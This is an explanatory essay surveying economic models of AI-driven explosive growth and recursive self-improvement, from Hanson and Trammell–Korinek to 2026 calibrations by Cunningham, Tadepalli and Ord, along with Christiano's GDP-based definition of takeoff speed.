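If machines can do everything workers do, a business owner can keep expanding production by spending part of the revenue on new machines. Some replace workers, and others serve as equipment for those replacements. The larger workforce earns more revenue, which pays for more machines. Economists call labour that can be built up in this way accumulable. Trammell and Korinek show that the annual growth rate is then sA − d, where s is the share of output that people invest, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and d is the share of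 machines that wear out each year.

Suppose a machine can build half of another machine in a year, people invest 40 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. The economy grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15 per cent a year, without any new inventions. If engineers improve the machines until each can build one whole machine a year, growth rises to 35 per cent, and it keeps rising as long as the machines keep improving.

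Trammell and Korinek call AI "transformative" when it lets capital replace labour well enough to drive growth by itself. Karnofsky's definition instead requires an effect as large as that of the industrial revolution. Trammell and Korinek's definition identifies a mechanism that would produce such an effect, so a forecaster could look for it before GDP had changed much. An older version of their review distinguishes a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is always finite, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date.

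This route is possible even if machines cannot do every job cheaply today, because robots that can do a job at a fixed cost will eventually be cheaper than workers if wages keep rising. Suppose a robot that could replace any worker cost $10 million a year to run and the average worker cost $50,000. With wages growing at 2 per cent a year, the robot would break even in about 270 years. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect rapid growth eventually, even if AI progress is slow. The date depends on how quickly the robot's cost falls, so their argument is of little use for forecasting it.

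### Hanson's model and his growth modes

Hanson reached a similar conclusion long before current AI. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) announced a formal model in which steady growth "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more". In a later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers help workers by getting better at the jobs they already do, and replace workers by taking over new ones. At first the help outweighs the replacement and wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. With cautious numbers, economic growth in the model rises from 4.3 per cent a year to roughly 40 per cent, about as fast as computing capacity was improving.

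The model takes the speed of technological progress as given, so the faster growth comes from multiplying the workforce rather than from faster invention. Hanson said at the time that he wanted to avoid being accused of having "cooked" his result. Models in which the economy produces its own inventions can give almost any growth rate, and economists agreed less about how to build them.

He also looked for precedents in the distant past. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued that the world economy has a slow and a fast mode. In the slow mode, people's preference for spending now rather than later limits investment returns. In the fast mode, only the world's total wealth limits investment. He extended historical trends and expected the economy to switch to the fast mode in about 150 years.

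Hanson has since described history as a series of growth modes (foraging, farming and industry), each much faster than the one before. The industrial revolution raised world growth from near zero to more than 2 per cent a year, so a large and lasting acceleration has happened before. But two transitions are far too few to date a third reliably, and neither shows that AI would cause it.

### Arguments for and against an explosion

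Tom Davidson's 2021 report set the threshold for explosive growth at 30 per cent a year. He argued that replacing labour with capital could restore a feedback loop in which more output leads to more ideas, which in turn raise output. Jones and Tonetti list his report, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and GATE, a 2025 model by Epoch AI, among the works that raise the possibility of explosive growth. Supporters also argue that developers could add digital workers much faster than a human population can grow.

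Supporters also point out that a temporary boom could be very large, because bottlenecks limit how far output can rise but not how quickly. If machines made 90 per cent of tasks free over 30 years and workers moved to the rest, reaching the limits of 10 and 100 times would mean growth of about 8 and 17 per cent a year. Growth would slow again only afterwards. In Jones and Tonetti's first scenario, growth accelerates gradually both because the remaining tasks are hard to substitute and because machines take them over slowly.

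A shortage of land or minerals could still slow an economy that no longer needed human labour. Trammell and Korinek calculate the effect of such a shortage when 5 per cent of income goes to natural resources and other inputs can partly replace them. Growth no longer accelerates without limit, but its steady rate rises more than tenfold. If technology alone adds 1 per cent a year, for example, growth rises from 1.5 to 20 per cent a year. If some resource were irreplaceable, the limit would be much tighter, because output could grow no faster than the supply of that resource.

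Companies might also lose their incentive to do research. A company pays for research because it expects to profit from the result until somebody makes a better product. If better products appeared every week, the profits might not cover the cost of the research, and companies would cut back. Trammell and Korinek note that in some standard growth models, growth stays steady for this reason even when research needs no human labour. Governments could pay for research that companies would not, so this obstacle applies only to a growth explosion driven by the market.

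### What if machines did the research but not everything else?

AI might take over research before it can cook, build or nurse, and Trammell and Korinek find that the long-run effect on growth could then be modest. Estimates for the whole economy suggest that technology advances about a third as fast as the number of researchers grows. If people are still essential to production, automating all research would raise growth in income per person from a third of the population's growth rate to half of it. With a population growing by 1 per cent a year, income growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

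A burst of rapid progress could still come first. If AI could think as efficiently as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. This capacity has doubled about every ten months. The burst might produce the robots that automate everything else, and then the modest long-run result would never apply. Research on AI itself might also have much better returns than research in general, which would make the feedback stronger.

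### The effect on wages

Wages can rise or fall in these models. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe work as a collection of tasks of different complexity, and machines take over increasingly complex ones. If machines become able to do every task by some finite date, wages rise at first, then fall and stagnate at a low level. In their slower scenarios, some tasks are still left for humans and wages can continue to grow.

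Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages a robust result. As long as machines are plentiful, each newly automated task lets people concentrate on work that is still scarce. They are less sure about the low final wage, because different versions of the model fit today's data equally well but give different wages after full automation. Some people may also pay extra for human carers, athletes or priests. High output therefore doesn't guarantee high wages, and a GDP forecast alone isn't enough to predict how most people will live.

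### Low estimates and what they leave out

Acemoglu's estimate is among the lowest. He calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or less than 1 per cent in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7 per cent over ten years. Both estimates use the same general approach, but the results depend heavily on judgements about which tasks AI will affect and how much it will save.

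O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) observe in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that low forecasts are based only on what recent models such as GPT-4 can do. AI researchers usually assume that AGI will arrive, while most economists do not. Trammell and Korinek also note that Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel focus more on the production of goods and services than on research, although scientists' tasks are among those that language models can affect most. A low estimate may therefore be right about the AI of 2024 but a poor forecast for the 2030s.

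The table arranges the main results by what each one assumes.

| Assumption | Predicted effect | Whose model |
|---|---|---|
| AI affects a limited set of production tasks over ten years | Productivity growth rises by less than 0.1 points a year, or by 0.7 | Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel |
| Software becomes free and nothing else changes | GDP rises once, by about 2% or less | Jones and Tonetti |
| All cognitive work becomes free and displaced workers stay idle | GDP rises once, by less than 20% | Jones and Tonetti |
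| Automation follows its historical pattern | Growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 | Jones and Tonetti |
| All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry | Growth nears 10% a year by 2040 and may then explode | Jones and Tonetti |
| Machines do all research, but production still needs people | Long-run growth per person rises by half, perhaps after a burst | Trammell and Korinek |
| Computers do most jobs and keep getting cheaper | Growth rises from 4.3% to about 40% a year | Hanson |
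| Machines do all work, but natural resources earn 5% of income | Steady growth rises more than tenfold | Trammell and Korinek |
| Machines do all work, keep improving and face no resource limit | Growth accelerates without limit | Trammell and Korinek |

The predictions vary mostly because the models make different assumptions about how much work machines can do, which is a question about AI rather than economics. The models mainly show what follows from each assumption. An AI system that could do 95 per cent of all work better than people would easily meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, but if the other 5 per cent stayed essential, growth might never reach 30 per cent a year.

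### The case from declining growth

World GDP grew by more than 5 per cent a year on average in the 1960s but by only about 3 per cent in the 2010s. Over the same period, computers spread from a few institutions to almost every workplace, and they had long been far better than people at arithmetic and storing information. Sceptics argue that if human thinking were the main limit on growth, handing more of it over to machines should have sped growth up. Progress in the fastest supercomputers has also slowed since some time between 2010 and 2015.

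In the task model, automating some tasks can leave growth steady or let it fall as long as people are essential for others. In Jones and Tonetti's first scenario, growth eventually explodes if machines can do everything, but it accelerates only slightly for decades. Falling growth is therefore evidence against a boom from partial automation, but weak evidence about what would happen if machines could do everything.

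Slower growth in world population since the 1960s also explains part of the decline. It directly reduces growth in total output. In Trammell and Korinek's models of research, it eventually reduces growth in the number of researchers as well, and so the flow of new ideas. If AI could do the research, growth in research would no longer depend on the birth rate. This reply assumes that AI can replace researchers, so it isn't evidence that AI will do so.

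Energy is a more direct obstacle. The world's energy use has moved closely with its output, so an explosion in output would probably need an explosion in energy production, but growth in energy production has been slowing too. O'Neill and colleagues also stress that economic activity is hard to separate from the use of energy and materials. They conclude that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, not that it is impossible. They propose caps on resource use, which would be a political limit on growth.

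Trammell and Korinek reply that less than 5 per cent of income goes to natural resources, and that this share is not noticeably rising, as it would be if resources were becoming a serious bottleneck. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Rare earth metals are widespread in low concentrations, so people could extract more of them with enough energy.

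So there is room for a great deal of growth, but explosive growth couldn't last very long. Energy use would take nearly 300 years to grow five-thousandfold at 3 per cent a year, and about 32 years at 30 per cent. Using the sunlight would also require building panels, grids and mines first. Trammell and Korinek's simplest equations assume that machines can produce a power station as easily as any other good, so they can't show how quickly the energy supply could expand.

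## When would AI research accelerate itself?

Power stations and mines take years to build, but an AI company can install better software overnight. AI research might therefore speed up long before the rest of the economy does.

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

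Good's conclusion depends on how much each machine improves on the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor designs one that is 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines keep improving indefinitely, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. In 2013 Yudkowsky analysed the returns on cognitive reinvestment to try to work out how quickly such gains shrink or grow.

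Bostrom expressed the question as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Recalcitrance is how hard a system is to improve. Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean design effort, adjusted for quality, while Yudkowsky measures it in bits. Engineers who work for a year on a machine without improving it have applied a lot of optimization power in Bostrom's sense, even if they score close to zero in Yudkowsky's.

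Once a machine does most of its own design work, the effort going into improving it rises with its intelligence. If doubling its intelligence doubles that effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles too, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance makes the disagreement clear, but nobody has a unit for either, and using the ratio also requires a scale for intelligence.

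### A condition for acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from algorithmic efficiency, which is easier to measure. Algorithms are twice as efficient if they can train a model to the same standard with half the computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time it takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700.

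Better algorithms affect the pace of further discovery in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, by giving researchers more to build on or by using up the easy ideas. They also produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. AI research accelerates itself if

a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient and AI capability stays the same. The same improvement raises AI capability by c per cent, and each 1 per cent increase in capability raises the rate of discovery by b per cent. The number of human researchers and the amount of hardware stay fixed.

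The threshold is 1 because progress is measured as a percentage. When algorithms are twice as good, researchers have to discover twice as much to improve them by the same percentage.

Suppose a is 0.4 and algorithms take six months to double in efficiency the first time. The table compares what happens when the loop through AI capability, b × c, is 0.5 and when it is 0.7.

| | Loop of 0.5 | Loop of 0.7 |
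|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 6.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 12 months | 3 months |

If the elasticities total 1.1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and an infinite number of doublings would take about seven and a half years. If they total 0.9, progress continues but keeps slowing down. Small errors in the elasticities can therefore change the forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

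In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that a is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. Studies of software and AI also suggest that progress would not accelerate without help from AI itself, so the loop through AI capability has to be strong enough to cause acceleration. Contrary to Good's argument, full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee a loop that strong, but one could start before automation is complete.

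A loop can also be strong enough to accelerate research for a while and then weaken. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check a change quickly, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster.

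### Has AI research reached the threshold?

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three quantities whose product must exceed 1.

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
2. The effect of algorithms on capability comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A 1 per cent increase in training computing power adds about 0.065 points to a model's score, and they assume that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms does the same.
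3. The effect of capability on research is how much each extra point raises research productivity. There is almost no direct evidence for this quantity.

They therefore calculate how large the third quantity would have to be. If 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1 per cent, a whole point must raise it by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

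The best available comparison suggests that engineers' productivity rises by about 9 per cent for each point a model gains. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which compounds to 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

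Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points works out at only about 4 per cent a point. The fourfold gain also comes from a survey in the system card for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Making engineers faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs computing power.

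But an average can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had raised productivity by 10 per cent and the last eight had multiplied it by 3.6, the total gain would still be fourfold, but productivity would have risen by more than 17 per cent a point over the last eight. The threshold is uncertain too. Most estimates have algorithms improving about threefold a year, but Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated tenfold in 2026. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent.

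Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself now but is getting stronger. That seems fair, mainly because the productivity figure is more likely to be too high than too low. But the conclusion is based on one survey and a few rough growth rates, so it is weak evidence about 2027 or 2028.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI system could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities appear in the condition for acceleration.

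An AI system that rewrites training software can try thousands of changes, measure the speed of each and keep the best. Testing a new way of running a hospital might take a year and involve hundreds of people. Progress could therefore accelerate in software, mathematics and games while hospitals changed slowly. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms would have to keep improving them at about the same rate, which might require data that nobody has collected.

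Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, though it could spread to other areas. An AI system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

This distinction also weakens their calibration. Some of the abilities that count towards the Epoch Capabilities Index matter much more to AI research than others, so the points a new model gains could be a poor guide to how much more useful it is to researchers.

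### More AI researchers and better ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats the number of AI researchers separately from what they can do. Many models instead add up all researchers into one quantity of research labour. This implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

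In this model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a company gets more and more virtual programmers, but they have to wait for its few human researchers to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same virtual workforce has to cover more tasks and does less of each.

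Tadepalli calculates a return for each. A return above 1 means doubling the total research done so far more than doubles what the research has to supply.

The efficiency return is the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient, while the research staff of leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4, which gives a return of 1.07. Doubling the total research done so far therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain required.

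The capability return is harder to calculate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. About 46 per cent of this growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power.
2. Short tasks are more common than long ones. From the lengths of METR's own tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people.
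3. As less work needs people, human researchers can concentrate on what remains, which raises the limit on total research. Doubling the research done so far raises this limit about 11 times, giving a return of 3.45.

Because these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for them.

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
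| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

The 49 per cent is the share of simulations in which an intelligence explosion occurs. It depends on the range of values Tadepalli chose for each input, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because the efficiency return is the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of simulations.

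The largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs is how fast AI is becoming more efficient. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year.

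By contrast, knowing the exact growth rate of the time horizon, which forecasters follow closely, would remove almost none of the uncertainty in this model's result.

The high value for the capability return may be unreliable, because the calculation assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. That pattern did not hold in the Center for AI Safety's tests on freelance projects. If AI research also includes short tasks that models can't do, a longer time horizon will not automate them.

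### Why do the two calibrations differ?

Both calibrations describe roughly the same period, but one suggests that AI research is below the threshold and the other that it is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, and Tadepalli puts it at 1.07. The calibrations differ more in how much extra research better algorithms produce.

The figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* imply that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms has recently added about 0.6 per cent to research effort, because people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's condition applies to a later stage, when AI does nearly all the tasks and the same improvement adds nearly 1 per cent. The first calculation therefore multiplies the return to research by about 0.6, and the second by about 1.

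Both could be right if AI research is below the threshold in 2026 and crosses it once AI does more of the work. But Tadepalli's result depends on past trends continuing until then, including the steady fall in the share of work that needs people.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, assume full automation from the start. The group of 22 includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They use estimates of the return to research in three branches of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. At the average estimate, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months, by which time AI is progressing more than ten times as fast as today.

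Two of the three estimates have margins of error that extend well below 1, and all three may be too high. They come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more hardware. The calculation also assumes that nothing else slows the research down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the evidence preliminary. They agree that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

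### When output pays for more computing power

All these calculations hold computing power fixed. In practice, better AI brings in money, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) as a network in which progress in one part of the economy speeds up progress in others. They combine the strength of all the feedback loops into one number, and growth accelerates if that number exceeds 1.

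A weak loop through money can be enough to make AI research accelerate itself. In the earlier example, however, the direct effect of 0.4 and the loop of 0.5 add up to 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues show that the same test can be done by dividing the loop by one minus the direct effect. Here that gives 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 0.83, which is also below the required 1.

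Now suppose that making AI 1 per cent more capable raises a company's revenue by only 0.1 per cent, and that the company spends the money on computing power and data. If 1 per cent more of both raises capability by 1 per cent, this spending adds 0.10 to the total. The company also uses some of the new chips for research. If 1 per cent more computing power for research speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent better algorithms raise capability by 1 per cent, the research adds another 0.08, which brings the total to just over 1.

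"Output" in the model can mean the GDP of a country or the revenue of one company. An AI company can therefore start such a loop before AI visibly affects GDP, and investors can pay for the chips in advance if they expect high profits. Davidson and colleagues also find that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

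This loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, because someone has to build the chip factories, data centres and power supplies. Local opposition can also delay it. In the United States, at least 20 data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

### How fast could the loop run?

A total above 1 implies that progress accelerates and, in simple models, becomes infinite by a certain date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that these models make such growth look much easier to achieve than it is, because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, AI improves in steps, since researchers have to develop a better system and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of each step the generation time.

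In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case where each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. If AIs doing the research take two years to complete the first doubling, they can then run on the faster computers and complete the next in one year, then six months, then three. After four years they would have completed infinitely many doublings.

If every step of self-improvement takes at least a month, there are at most 48 steps in four years, so capability stays finite even if each step brings an enormous improvement. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite by a certain date only if the time per step falls towards zero quickly enough and the gains add up without limit. Each gain can be very small if the steps shorten fast enough.

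Large training runs can now take three months or more. Some improvements, such as changes to the software tools around a model, are much faster, but Ord expects developers to use up most of those gains quickly unless they also improve the model. He thinks it plausible that progress would speed up while AI replaced human researchers, then grow exponentially at a much faster but steady rate once the improvement steps could get no shorter, and finally level off.

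Such an explosion could still be dangerous. If AI research ran ten times as fast as before and never accelerated again, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Evidence that progress is accelerating now would not show how far it will go, because that depends on how the feedback loop behaves at levels of capability nobody has observed.

Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Computers' chess ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate, while their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have risen exponentially, even though both are based on the same games. A model's time horizon could even become infinite without an intelligence explosion, if it stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task METR tests.

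Ord also points out that many models of an intelligence explosion have computing efficiency as their main variable and do not measure intelligence. Growth in these models means more AI researchers of the same ability, so he suggests "labour explosion" as a more accurate name. Someone who defines intelligence by efficiency, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, could accept the original name, but someone who defines it by success in many environments would want to know what the extra researchers could do that a smaller number couldn't.

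### What AI companies report

The companies automating AI research have most of the relevant data. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic's Favaro and Wright (2026) divided the company's model research into 378 types of task and weighted each by the staff time it takes. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

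That is rapid growth, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and has not published the rating for each one. It has also reported no sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress. The rapid growth and the lack of a doubling are consistent. If 26 per cent of the tasks took no time and people moved to the rest, the earlier formula for bottlenecks gives a maximum speed-up of 1.35 times if tasks can't replace each other, and about 2.2 times at the elasticity Tadepalli uses. At 90 per cent, the maximum would be 10 times and about 370 times, respectively. The lack of a doubling so far is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if Claude led most of the work.

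Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, as the study of a large software company by He and colleagues suggests. A comparison of research decisions is more informative, because choosing what to try next is often seen as the hardest part of research to automate. Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers in 64 per cent of cases, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

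OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted between four and eight hours. The system can therefore save researchers a lot of time, but it doesn't yet reliably do such tasks alone.

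OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. But the share measures an input to research. If algorithms haven't improved as quickly, the return to research has fallen, which would make acceleration harder.

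All of these reports come from companies that sell AI and want to attract investors and staff. The reports agree on the direction of change, and independent tests also show AI getting better at research tasks. But none of them measures how much faster algorithms improve when AI becomes more capable, which is the number needed to check whether the condition holds.

### Scarce computing power

Researchers test most ideas for improving AI by training models, which takes computing power. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power for the final training of its products, and most of the rest for experiments and for models it did not release. If experiments already use so much of the supply, adding researchers may mainly lengthen the wait for computing power.

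Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much of it as current models do. But running them would use computing power that could otherwise go to experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so the 49 per cent figure doesn't account for this limit.

Whether a shortage of computing power would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, experiments will need more computing power with each new generation, and the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. If small experiments can predict what will work in large models, a shortage would hold research back much less. Developers already make some predictions of this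 kind. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

A related problem is that many improvements work well only in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as computing power grows contributed a factor of about 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 from changes that work equally well at any scale. If hardware stopped growing, better algorithms might soon have little effect. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers looked for methods that use more computing power because they expected to have more of it each year. With fixed hardware they might look for other methods, though nobody knows how many they would find.

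### Lossy self-improvement

Self-improvement may also be lossy, meaning that part of each gain is lost before it helps produce the next one. An AI system might write code that passes its tests but that engineers reject, or speed up a step that wasn't delaying the research. Chan and colleagues note that systems that do well on benchmarks sometimes don't make people more productive, and that GPT-6 Astra still can't solve some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

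Such losses multiply. Suppose a model is 20 per cent better on coding tests, but only half of that gain carries over to real programming, and programming is only half of the research. The research then speeds up by about 5 per cent. If this much is lost in every round, the loop might never reach the threshold, even if each new model is clearly better than the last.

Lossy improvement could still be very fast. If the companies' computing power keeps growing, progress doesn't have to sustain itself, and even a modest contribution from AI would speed it up. Better AI may also reduce the losses by checking its own code more reliably or choosing more useful experiments. The objection is stronger against a runaway explosion than against several more years of rapid progress.

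A shortage of data could also slow progress, because the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers can replace much of this text by having models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment, so progress there could fall behind progress in AI research.

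AI companies could measure the feedback loop more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. A cheaper version would give the teams different amounts of AI labour instead. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

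## Is GDP a good measure of takeoff?

Outsiders can't run experiments inside AI companies, so they need a public sign that a takeoff has begun. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed world output, the combined GDP of all countries. He predicted a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

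Bostrom classified takeoffs by length alone. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts points out that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Christiano's definition is based on an event that anyone can look for in published statistics.

The answer affects what people should do now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people who expect a slower takeoff should put more effort into steering governments and companies, while those who expect a sudden one should concentrate on getting the technical details right in advance, because whoever builds the first such AI will control what follows.

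### From doubling times to growth rates

Output that doubles in n years grows by an average of 2^(1/n) − 1 a year. That is 4.7 per cent a year for a doubling in 15 years, 9.1 per cent for eight years, 19 per cent for four years and 100 per cent for one year. World output grew by about 3 per cent a year in the 2010s, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years.

The table shows two imaginary paths that start from an output of 100 and double in year 5. Only the gradual path meets Christiano's definition, because its output had already doubled in the previous four years.

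| Year | Gradual path: growth | Gradual path: output | Abrupt path: growth | Abrupt path: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 12% | 118 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 25% | 147 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 40% | 206 | 5% | 116 |
| 5 | 100% | 412 | 100% | 232 |

Growth of 3, 10, 15 and 30 per cent in the four years before the year of doubling would also fail the test, because output would have risen by only 69 per cent. Yet anyone living through those years would have noticed something extraordinary happening.

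A calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how quickly AI can grow without breaking the rule that total output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles in one year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. Four years before it reached 100 per cent, AI output was about 1 per cent of human output, so its growth roughly doubled total output over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, total output would first double in one year when AI output rose from 12.5 to 125 per cent of human output. Over the previous four years, total output would have risen by only about 27 per cent, assuming human output grew 3 per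 cent a year.

The threshold in this simple case is therefore a tripling of AI output each year. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* also mentions two complications that would make the takeoff slower. Investment in AI may grow more slowly once it is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and doubling the number of researchers usually doesn't double the speed of research.

"Slow takeoff" is a confusing name, since Christiano's point was that AI would affect the world more, and sooner, than in a fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* observes that if both kinds of takeoff reach superintelligence on the same date, output is higher in the slow one until then. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because people will otherwise take "slow" to mean that advanced AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky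 rejected the assumption of a common date, because he thought people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come later, counting from today.

### Why would weaker AI transform the economy first?

Christiano thought economic output was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantages. Output also combines AI's uses in medicine, manufacturing and everything else that people pay for, so nobody has to decide in advance which use will matter most. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Christiano said that money had been the only general way to judge whether an AI system was a big deal. Without that measure, people can dismiss any awkward example by arguing that few had cared about the problem.

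Christiano's prediction rests on an argument about investment. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that could still transform the world. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then it would have been worth spending half that sum six months earlier on an AI that could only transform the world, because that AI would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. He expected the gap between AI that could produce 50 per cent growth and AI that could produce 100 per cent growth to last years.

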